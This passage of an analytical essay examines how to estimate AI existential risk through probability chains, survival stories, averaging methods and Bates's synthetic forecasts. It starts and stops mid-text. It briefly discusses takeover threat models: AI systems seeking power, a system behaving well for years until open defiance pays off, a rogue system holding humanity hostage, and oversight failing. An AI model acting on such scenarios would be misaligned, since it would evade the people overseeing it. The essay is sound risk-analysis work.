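|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 35.0% | |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 40% | 31.2% | 48.0% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 7.3% | 11.2% |
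| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| **All six happen** | | **5.1%** | **7.9%** |

On these numbers, the most likely single course, at 35%, is that the systems are still not feasible in 2070. The next most likely, at 31%, is that people build them and find that making them safe isn't much harder than making them unsafe. In about 95% of cases, at least one step in the chain doesn't happen.

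Carlsmith published these numbers in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and called them highly unstable even then. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. His 35% for the systems never becoming feasible now looks the most outdated, because MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. The last column of the table therefore assumes step 1 is true and keeps the other credences. The most likely course is then that safe systems are not much harder to build, at 48%, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 7.9%. That is still below Carlsmith's later figure, so he must also have become more worried about at least one of the later steps.

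Humanity might not survive even if the chain stops, because Carlsmith left out catastrophes that happen after 2070 or that don't involve AI systems seeking power. He said that there are plenty of other ways to worry about AI. Reaching the end of the chain also doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

The table also shows that the many-routes argument applies to step 5. An AI system that can try a hundred ways of taking over makes that step more likely, and Carlsmith's 40% for it is open to challenge. He thought that people might contain a series of worsening failures and respond with recalls, new laws or even bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He also noted that a system might behave well for years after its release, until open defiance was worth the risk. If we set step 5 to 100% and take step 1 as true, the probability of catastrophe is 19.8%.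 Reaching 90%, still assuming step 1, would require about 98% confidence in each of steps 2 to 6.

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The number of routes to extinction cannot alone explain the gap between that figure and Carlsmith's estimate. At least as much of the gap comes from disagreement about the earlier steps, above all whether developers will manage to build systems whose goals are safe for people.

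### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks chains like this make almost anything look improbable, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A standard example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver described six stages Trump would have to get through, and a 50% chance at each gave him about a 2% chance of getting through them all. But if Trump had survived three stages, his critics had probably misjudged him, and his chance of surviving the next one should have been well above 50%.

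Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, divides the fallacy into three parts. People don't change their minds enough after imagining that an earlier stage has happened. They forget that events could reach the same end without passing through every stage. They also tend to give each stage a middling probability, so adding stages drives the combined probability toward zero.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, was answering a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book by Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of a philosophy blogger. The review gives five ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

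- Nobody ever builds AI agents that could seize power: 10%.
- Ordinary training turns out to make them safe enough: 70%.
- Researchers find better alignment methods, and developers use them: 70%.
- A near miss scares people into shutting dangerous systems down: 60%.
- The systems try to defeat humanity and can't: 20%.

The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The most likely single course, at 63%, is that people build powerful agents and ordinary training makes them safe. Since that is more than half, survival must also be the most probable outcome.

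Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because his probabilities already took the earlier failures into account. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they believe a detailed story without multiplying the probabilities of everything it requires. Even someone who thinks each of the five protections has a 90% chance of failing should put the chance of all five failing at only 59%.

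Harms replied that describing an estimate as "given that the earlier stages failed" does not guarantee that it takes those failures into account. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his estimates partly by taking an outside view of each stage, which always leaves considerable doubt. Harms showed that the same habit can produce a pessimistic answer. If humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a hundred years, starting in 2026, and someone decides that a 99% chance of survival feels about right for a typical year, the probability of extinction within the century is 63%. As with the ten dangers, small doubts about each stage add up to lower the probability of any outcome that requires every stage to turn out a particular way.

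The objection is not a reason to stop multiplying, but it does tell a reader which numbers to check. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, then alignment is probably harder than most people hoped, and this should lower the estimate for better methods too. Suppose that estimate falls from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a successful shutdown falls from 60% to 30%. Neither change is drastic, but together they raise the probability of catastrophe from 2.6% to 9.1%. (Someone unsure about the stage probabilities themselves has a further problem, since one mistaken belief about AI could throw off several of them at once.)

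Harms also lists paths that the five stages miss. People could use an obedient superintelligence to build a biological weapon. One rogue system could hold humanity hostage while the rest behaved well. People might gradually lose their influence by handing over decisions to keep up with competitors. Bentham's Bulldog had put the risk from other uses of AI at about 8%, separately from his chain. Adding this to the chain's 2.6% gives 10.6%, about four times the figure from the chain alone.

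### Survival as the outcome that needs a story

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask for an explanation of how humanity survives. They suppose that AI will destroy humanity if it becomes extremely powerful and nothing intervenes, and they describe four ways out:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
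- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Each story has problems. AI keeps attracting money and talent, and a system would not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous if millions of copies ran the economy and the weapons. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but each country gains by continuing to develop AI. AI systems may compete with people for resources, and human control may obstruct the systems' goals. Oversight has to keep working for thousands of years, including whenever new capabilities get ahead of the methods for controlling them.

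The paper compares the situation to tossing up to four coins, where the first head saves humanity and four tails destroy it. With fair coins, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. The paper then calculates the total probability of destruction for several imaginary forecasters. The table splits three of those totals into separate paths.

| How it ends | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
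|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Cultural plateau | 18.0% | 28.5% | 9.0% |
| Alignment | 36.0% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| Oversight | 14.4% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Destruction | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |
| **All four survival stories** | **78.4%** | **52.1%** | **34.4%** |

For the cultural plateau fan, the most likely single course of events is destruction, at 47.9%, well ahead of a successful ban at 28.5%. But she should still expect humanity to survive, because the four survival stories add up to 52.1%.

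Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who estimates the risk as very low has to be remarkably confident that at least one of the four stories will come true. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of one plateau or the other still needs at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works, or the probability of destruction exceeds 5%. If each story has between a 5% and a 25% chance, the probability of destruction lies between 32% and 81%. The paper gives 24% for the lower figure, but four failures at 75% each come to 32%.

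Mathematically, this is the same kind of chain as Carlsmith's, but different claims sound speculative. A skeptic who gives 10% to each of four unproven steps toward catastrophe gets a risk of 0.01%, but would get 66% by giving 10% to each of four unproven ways to survive. The wording of the question can easily influence people's estimates, so it is worth estimating the risk both ways and seeing whether the answers are close.

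"Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The totals cover a period of a few thousand years. They are therefore not comparable with Carlsmith's figure for 2070.

The coin tosses give the right answer only if the four stories cover every way of surviving. In a published reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a way of surviving that fits none of them well. Many superhuman systems might exist, most with goals that people dislike, and none might be able to take over because the others would stop it. People would survive without a plateau, alignment or oversight. Dung compares this to the present, in which no single person can destroy humanity and those who might want to are unlikely to organize.

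In their preprint, Cappelen and colleagues counted such a standoff as an extreme case of oversight, along with rescue by God or by aliens. Dung replies that classifying it this way helps only if the forecaster had the standoff in mind when estimating the chance that oversight works. If she was thinking only about humans monitoring machines, her estimate of survival is too low. He doesn't think an "anything else" story solves the problem either, because nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what it contains.

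That goes too far, because leaving out Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for the unknown assigns it a probability of zero, which is usually a worse guess than whatever a forecaster would enter, hard as the line is to fill in. Dung's own proposal, which uses incomplete lists to set limits on the risk, is more useful. The total probability of the listed destruction stories gives a lower limit because the list will miss some ways to die, and subtracting the total for the survival stories from 100% gives an upper limit because that list will miss some ways to survive. If a forecaster's destruction stories add up to 12% and her survival stories to 70%, the risk is between 12% and 30%. If the lower limit is above the upper one, she has made a mistake.

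These limits are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. A forecaster who gives alignment a 50% chance may consider only whether AI systems do what they are told, and forget that someone could tell them to build a weapon. Some of the outcomes she counted as survival would then end in destruction, so her upper limit is too low.

### What ruling out a path shows

Another way to test a claim that many paths lead to extinction is to examine the paths one at a time. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), describes doing this with an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then examined whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, biological pathogens or climate change, leaving aside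 whether it would try.

Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not contaminate all usable farmland. Pathogens were a more plausible threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people. Vermeer judged that extinction would be very hard for AI to cause, though not impossible.

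Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 20%, with 2% from nuclear war, 6% from pathogens, 1% from climate change and 11% from everything else. If Vermeer convinces her that some people would survive any nuclear war, she moves that 2% to survival. Her total falls only to 18%, because the rest of the risk comes from other causes.

Her total may not fall even that far, because the effect of closing one path depends on whether something is looking for another. If the 2% stood for accidents, such as a faulty early-warning system, then ruling out extinction by nuclear war removes it. If it stood for an AI system choosing the best available weapon, the system might choose a pathogen instead, and the total could stay at 20%. Similarly, a beginner would still lose to Stockfish if it couldn't use one of its openings.

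The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on public awareness of these risks, made a similar point in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an AI system in control of the world could order some people to kill others or have a small group make weapons under false pretenses. It added that the system would have no deadline, since it could stay in control for billions of years. This is a fair criticism of treating three methods as the only ones. But it assumes that AI has already taken control and wants everyone dead, and Vermeer's study did not address how likely either is.

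Vermeer's findings are most useful against people who move too quickly from "disaster" to "extinction". They have little bearing on permanent disempowerment. A related mistake is to dismiss the whole risk after rejecting one kind of scenario. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people have done this after deciding that a rogue superintelligence is implausible. In his view, the more basic danger is that superintelligence will make it easier for anyone to create very destructive technologies, whether or not AI goes rogue.

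### Questions to ask about a set of paths

If two paths can happen together, adding their probabilities counts some worlds twice. Suppose misuse of AI and misaligned AI each have a 10% chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one of them does is 20% if they never happen together, 19% if they are independent, and 10% if they always happen together. Sienicki and Sienicki group the dangers into misaligned systems, misuse, failures within organizations and competitive pressure. They decline to combine the four into a single probability because these are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. For instance, competition can weaken safeguards, and someone may misuse a system that acts on its own.

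Many paths to an outcome add less to its probability when they share a cause. If a misaligned superintelligence existed and had fifty ways to kill everyone, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 99.5%. But if there is only a 5% chance that such a system ever exists, the total risk is just under 5%, and another fifty methods would barely change it. Safeguards can also share a cause of failure. Four safeguards that each fail half the time will all fail in 6.25% of cases if they are independent, but in 50% if the same weakness defeats all of them.

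*What is left over?* Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that keeps the remainder in view. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization that AI helps to cause. Let E be any of three permanent endings, namely extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all three if C happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers futures such as one in which people slowly hand decisions over to machines and permanently lose their influence without any disaster. If C has a probability of 20% and Q is 75%, the first part is 5%. If the last term is 4%, the total is 9%. A forecaster who studies only disasters will report 5%, which is correct only if the last term is zero.

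The formula also helps explain why a safety measure can look like a setback when it reduces the total risk. Suppose a new safeguard prevents mostly the milder catastrophes, so that P(C) falls from 20% to 10%, while the probability of a catastrophe that ends permanently badly falls from 5% to 4%. The chance of avoiding a permanently bad ending once a catastrophe has begun then drops from 75% to 60%.

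Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for any of these terms, and the last is especially hard to estimate. A forecaster can still give a range. If she puts the risk through catastrophe at 5% and the remainder at between 0% and 10%, her total is between 5% and 15%.

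## When "world" means a level of risk

A forecaster who can only place the risk somewhere between 5% and 15% is unsure about the level of risk as well as the outcome. People often express this kind of doubt by saying "we probably live in a low-risk world", where "world" means a hypothesis about the level of risk. The speaker means that she gives more than half her credence to hypotheses on which AI is fairly safe. She can do so and still think a catastrophe is quite likely overall.

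Alex Bates, a health economist, illustrates the idea with a house. A buyer hears that houses like hers have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells her that the 10% is only an average. Houses wired by an incompetent electrician named Smith have a 50% chance of fire each year, and all the others have a 1% chance. For these to average 10%, the chance that Smith wired her house must be about 18%. She therefore has an 82% chance of living in a low-risk house, but until she finds out who did the wiring, her probability of a fire this year is still 10%:

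0.184 × 50% + 0.816 × 1% ≈ 10%

The 10% is her expected risk. For AI, with h standing for a risk hypothesis, the calculation is:

expected risk = Σ P(h) × P(catastrophe | h), over all hypotheses h

A person's expected risk equals her probability of catastrophe. If she says "We probably live in a low-risk world", she tells us only that she puts most of her credence in low-risk hypotheses, not how high the risk is under the others.

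### Five thousand synthetic forecasts

The best-known argument that we probably live in a low-risk world is in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), an essay posted online under the name Froolow. Bates wrote it for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. The Fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if anyone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual tasks. It gave 3% as an example of a figure that would drastically change its plans. Bates argued that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

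He surveyed readers of three online communities that discuss AI risk. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's six steps, assumed that AGI exists, and asked for the probability of each step given the ones before it.

| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
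| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the opportunity to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to permanently disempower nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

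The chain includes the third step because the Fund asked only about AGI that gets out of control. A respondent who thinks that someone will almost certainly use AGI to attack humanity would give this step a low probability, and that answer would count as evidence for a low-risk world.

Multiplying the averages hides how much the respondents disagreed, so Bates generated 5,000 "synthetic forecasts". For each one, a computer picked a respondent at random for each of the six steps and multiplied their answers together. One forecast might combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of whether people could stop a rogue system.

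About half of them gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Their simple mean was about 9.6%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6% because he used the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To average N forecasts this way, one multiplies their odds, takes the Nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Forecasts very close to 0% or 100% have much more influence on this average than on a simple mean.

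When Bates used only the experts' answers, or an adjusted set of estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%. He also varied each of Carlsmith's own figures by no more than 1%, and the forecasts stayed close to Carlsmith's total. This showed that the wide range came from disagreement in the answers, not from a mistake in the method.

The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a contest run by another funder, Open Philanthropy. Schukraft cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

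### Where the method came from

Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilizations, but nobody has found any. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply single best guesses for several factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets where life appears.

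Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show what goes wrong. In it, the chance that a star gives rise to a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each factor is set to its best guess, 0.1, the product is one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilizations is then 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

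They then did the same with real estimates, mixing the values that different researchers had published for each factor. The resulting distribution had a mean of 53 million civilizations and a median of 100. It still gave about a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, so an apparently empty galaxy should not be very surprising.

### Why high answers do not cancel low ones

Unusually high and low answers roughly cancel out over six steps only if the differences are small, though people tend to assume they always will. For example, 50% times 70% is 35%, almost the same as 60% times 60%. A very low answer is harder to offset. Six steps at 60% give a total of 4.7%, and changing one of them to 10% divides that total by six. Raising another from 60% to 100%, the highest possible answer, multiplies the total by only five thirds, so it would take four answers of 100% to make up for a single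 10%.

This explains why low totals are common among the synthetic forecasts, but it does not mean that uncertainty makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose each of the six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, so the average is still 60%. If the steps vary independently, there are 64 equally likely combinations.

| Steps at 90% | Combinations (out of 64) | Risk of catastrophe |
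|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53.1% |
| 5 | 6 | 17.7% |
| 4 | 15 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

In 42 of the 64 combinations, the risk is 2% or less. The median is 2.0%, less than half of the original 4.7%. But the mean is still 4.7%, because the few high-risk combinations offset the many low-risk ones. Someone who holds these beliefs can truthfully say that we probably live in a world where the risk is no more than 2%, even though her probability of catastrophe is still 4.7%.

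*A model based approach to AI existential risk*, an article from a project that builds interactive models of AI risk, gives the general rule. For any two uncertain quantities x and y, where E means the average:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much x and y tend to be high or low together. If they are independent, it is zero, and the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The same is true for any number of independent steps, so how widely each step varies doesn't affect the result as long as its average stays the same.

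Bates's data support this. In answer to a question about his essay, he multiplied the simple means of the answers to each of the six steps and got 9.74%. The simple mean of his synthetic forecasts, which take the uncertainty into account, is almost the same at 9.65%, and he attributed the small gap to missing answers. His contrast between 18.7% and 1.6% therefore exaggerates the effect of uncertainty. He got 18.7% by taking the geometric mean of odds at each step, where a few answers very close to 100% can pull the average up. He got 1.6% by applying the same kind of average to the totals, where answers very close to zero pull it down.

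The article on modeling found the same pattern when it added increasing uncertainty to Carlsmith's figures. The median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean fell only slightly. The mean fell at all only because the model held the median of each step fixed instead of its mean.

Letting the factors vary does change the answer for the Fermi paradox. In the nine-factor example, the expected number of civilizations remains 100, as the theory predicts. But the question was how likely the galaxy is to be empty, which the average does not determine. If a coin flip decides whether a galaxy gets 200 civilizations or none, the average is 100, but half of all such galaxies are empty. With AI, the quantity that varies is already the probability of extinction, so its mean is the answer.

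### Which average to bet on

Critics made the same point about Bates's headline figure. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader imagined flipping a fair coin to decide which of two biased coins to flip next. One biased coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, the simple mean of the two probabilities. Their geometric mean is only about 10%. The same calculation gives about 10% for tails, so the two results add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

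That example fails as an objection to Bates, who averaged odds, not probabilities. The geometric mean of odds gives the correct 50% here, but only because the two coins are equally biased in opposite directions.

The same critic offered another example without that symmetry. A player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player doesn't know which. Her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a simple mean of 25%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%. (The comment gives 9.85%, which comes from reading the odds as a probability.) Suppose a bet pays her $80 if she wins and costs her $20 if she loses. At 25%, the bet is worth $5 on average and she should take it. At 9%, it appears to lose about $11 on average. If she played many times, with a new unknown coin each time, she would win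 about a quarter of the games and make money.

Another reader checked the headline figure of 1.6% against the essay's own distribution. Bates had reported a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. That possibility alone contributes at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

Bates agreed that the simple mean was right for the coins, but still weakly preferred the geometric mean in his own case. He mainly replied that no single number can represent the whole distribution. He compared relying on an average to making trousers for the average person, who has slightly fewer than two legs. The comparison is fair for deciding what to prepare for, since perhaps no plausible hypothesis puts the risk at exactly 9.6%, but it does not help estimate how likely a catastrophe is, which was the contest's question.

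The geometric mean of odds is still useful for combining several people's opinions. Suppose three forecasters give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10 on the same question. The geometric mean is 1 to 100, or about 1%, while the simple mean of their probabilities is 3.4%. If new evidence makes each forecaster multiply their odds by ten, the geometric mean also rises tenfold, whereas the odds implied by the simple mean rise only about sevenfold. Defenders of the geometric mean also point to two large tests on real forecasts in which it was more accurate.

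But if the three figures are the risks under three rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is correct, and each has a credence of one third, the law of total probability gives an overall risk of 3.4%. The method of averaging is not a matter of choice here, because averaging the odds would give a total inconsistent with the probabilities that went into it.

Bates's essay uses a method for pooling opinions to get 1.6% from 5,000 forecasts, then describes the same forecasts as worlds we might live in. If they are equally likely worlds, the probability of catastrophe is about 9.6%. The 1.6% figure may be a reasonable summary if the forecasts are opinions, but then the share of them below 3%, which is half, describes the mixture of opinions and not the probability that we live in a low-risk world.

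### People whose opinions hang together

The mixing itself also needs defending. One critic imagined giving equal weight to two people, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of the six steps 10%, for a total of one in a million, while Bjorn gives each step 99%, for a total of 94%. If one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. Combining the same two totals by the geometric mean of odds gives 0.4%.

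Mixing their answers step by step also lowers the result, because most synthetic forecasts include several of Aida's low answers. The next table separates the effect of mixing from the effect of the average and gives the equivalent figures for Bates's survey.

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Aida and Bjorn, each person's answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Aida and Bjorn, answers mixed | 2.6% | 0.1% |
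| Bates's survey, each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Bates's survey, answers mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing treats Aida and Bjorn as if each were probably right about some steps and wrong about others, which makes sense if their disagreements are unrelated. But two people rarely differ so consistently by chance. Aida and Bjorn probably disagree about something more basic, such as how quickly AI will improve or how competently governments will respond, and whoever is right about that is likely to be right about several steps. If Bjorn turned out to be badly wrong about one step, that would be a reason to trust him less on the others.

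Bates thought this was the strongest objection to his essay. He examined how the respondents' answers were related and found more links than chance would produce, though most involved the difficulty of alignment. He estimated that mixing might have lowered his result by about half, which he considered tolerable because the estimates differ by factors of ten or more. In the case of Aida and Bjorn, he preferred 0.4% to 47%, since a simple mean treats Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1%. He is right about the mean, but this hardly matters, because anyone who gives Bjorn's view a credence of one half has accepted a risk of at least 47%, however low Aida's estimate is.

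The survey's simple mean drops from 17.3% to 9.6% with mixing. Apart from the effect of missing answers, this drop is the covariance that mixing removed, so it shows how much the links matter. Removing the links is useful if they come from respondents who give high or low answers to everything. But if they exist because the same facts make several steps more likely, mixing discards real information and the result is too low.

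The headline figure was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation that he had overlooked.

More basically, a survey of single numbers cannot show how each respondent divides their credence among risk hypotheses. Suppose one person is certain that a fair coin flip in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. Another thinks there is an even chance that alignment is easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk. Both will answer 50%. The synthetic forecasts would look the same whether every respondent was like the first person or every respondent was like the second. Yet only people like the second think there is a good chance that we live in a low-risk world. The spread in Bates's results measures disagreement between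 people, which may be much wider or narrower than any one person's uncertainty about the level of risk.

Links between steps also matter when a forecaster starts from ignorance. Cappelen and colleagues got a 6.25% risk by giving each of four survival stories a 50% chance. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no idea about the chances should not use 50% for all four, because the best tools for overseeing powerful AI will probably be AI systems themselves, and those tools fail if alignment fails. If half of the possible methods of oversight depend on aligned AI, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25% once alignment fails, and the risk rises to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on aligned AI and another third on a successful ban, the risk is 10.4%.

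Grossi also explains how the failure of one protection might cause another to fail. A disaster could frighten people into cutting off research, and if someone built a powerful system anyway, the methods for controlling it would be out of date. His exact figures depend on treating every unknown as an even chance, and he shows how unreliable that is. Adding "some other survival story" at 50% halves the original risk to 3.1%. If that is split into four separate stories, each at 50%, the risk falls to 0.4%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

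### Turning the chain upside down

Bates's chain makes low-risk hypotheses common because catastrophe requires every step. If survival required every step instead, the same uncertainty would make high-risk hypotheses common. For example, if survival required solving six problems, each with either a 30% or a 90% chance of being solved, the 64 combinations above would give the chance of survival. In 42 of them, that chance would be 2% or less, so most hypotheses would put the risk at 98% or more. Someone could then use the same numbers for the steps to claim that we probably live in an extremely high-risk world.

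The extra uncertainty does not change the mean in this version either, and the expected risk stays at 95.3%. A forum comment about this kind of reversal, posted on another author's essay, mistakenly said that the mean does change. It claimed that uncertainty lowers both the mean and the median risk when catastrophe requires every step, and raises both when survival requires every step. It cited Jensen's inequality, a theorem about what happens to the average of a curved function when its input varies.

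The claim about the median is right for chains like these, but the claim about the mean is wrong if the steps are independent and their averages stay fixed. The product is linear in each step, so Jensen's inequality doesn't change its average. The inequality does matter if all the steps rise and fall together, but the effect is the opposite of what the comment claims. Suppose there is an even chance that all six steps are at 30% or that all six are at 90%. The average of the product is then 26.6%, compared with 4.7% if every step is fixed at 60%. Linked uncertainty therefore raises the expected risk if catastrophe needs every step, and lowers it from 95.3% to 73.4% if survival needs every step.

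"Catastrophe happens if all six steps happen" means the same as "catastrophe happens unless at least one step fails", so the probabilities are identical however uncertain the steps are. In Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories, one success is enough, so uncertainty about them still makes low-risk hypotheses more common. Uncertainty makes high-risk hypotheses more common only if humanity needs several things to go right and a single failure is fatal.

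Which structure fits AI therefore matters more than how much uncertainty to add. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* argues that a chain in which survival needs every step omits the possibility of muddling through, which is how humanity has got past earlier threats. It adds that a long chain in which catastrophe needs every step is likely to miss other routes to catastrophe. Nate Soares thinks the structure in which survival needs every step is closer to the truth, because many groups are working on AGI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The article recommends being uncertain about the structure itself.

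Expected risk can also include uncertainty about whether catastrophe or survival needs a long chain of events. Suppose a forecaster has 70% credence that catastrophe needs a long chain of failures, which gives a risk of 10%, and 30% credence that survival needs a long chain of successes, which gives a risk of 90%. Her expected risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 34%. She thinks we probably live in a low-risk world, but the high-risk case contributes 27 of those 34 percentage points.

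### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Any calculation of risk could be wrong in ways that its author has not noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument for a certain level of risk really gives the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is:

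P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Scientists consider some disasters almost impossible, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Suppose a report puts the chance of such a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

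Ord and colleagues note that the formula also pulls very high estimates down. Suppose someone finds an argument for doom convincing. If it is sound, the risk is 99%. She is 80% confident in it, and thinks the risk would be 10% if it were wrong. Her probability of catastrophe is:

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10% = 81%

If she tells people the risk is 99%, she is reporting the risk under her favorite hypothesis, not her expected risk. For her expected risk to reach 95% with the same fallback of 10%, she would have to be almost 96% confident in the argument. A skeptic can make the same mistake in the other direction. If he is 80% confident in an argument that puts the risk at 1%, and would otherwise put it at 30%, his expected risk is 6.8%, nearly seven times the argument's 1%.

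To judge how much confidence an argument deserves, Ord and colleagues suggest considering separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For AI, the theory might be a general account of how capable systems pursue goals, and the model might describe how companies will train and release them. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance given an adequate theory, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has about an 80% chance of being sound.

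Even 80% could be too high. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, because badly flawed papers can go unretracted. Errors are harder to find in arguments about superintelligence, because nobody has yet been able to study such systems, whereas scientists can test most of what biomedical papers describe.

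The fallback figure is just as hard to choose, and it should not automatically be low. A flawed argument for doom may exaggerate the danger, but it may also reach roughly the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. If the person in the example put the risk given a flawed argument at 50% instead of 10%, her total would be 89%.

A second argument can justify more confidence if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is only a 4% chance that both fail. If either one is enough to imply a 99% risk, the expected risk rises from 81% to 95%. But if both assume that training cannot give AI systems acceptable goals, and that assumption is the one most likely to be wrong, they will usually fail together and the second adds very little confidence.

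## Reading forecasts that name a year

People who argue about AI risk often give a date instead of a probability. "Superhuman AI in 2028" can mean that 2028 is more likely than any other single year (the mode), or that there is an even chance by some point in 2028 (the median). It can also be shorthand for another cumulative probability, such as a 25% chance by the end of 2028.

Suppose a forecaster has these credences about when some AI milestone will arrive:

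| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In that year | 8% | 18% | 15% | 12% | 9% | 38% |
| By the end of that year | 8% | 26% | 41% | 53% | 62% | |

The forecaster's most likely year is 2028, her median is 2030, and she gives a 74% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2028. The median is later than the mode because the milestone could arrive at most a year or so before 2028 but decades after it. The last column covers many years, so its total doesn't make any one of them more likely than 2028. It also includes the possibility that the milestone never arrives, so the forecast has no mean, which is one reason to report medians for dates.

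### One percent a year

The gap between mode and median can be much wider. Suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of dying out in each year that it reaches. Then:

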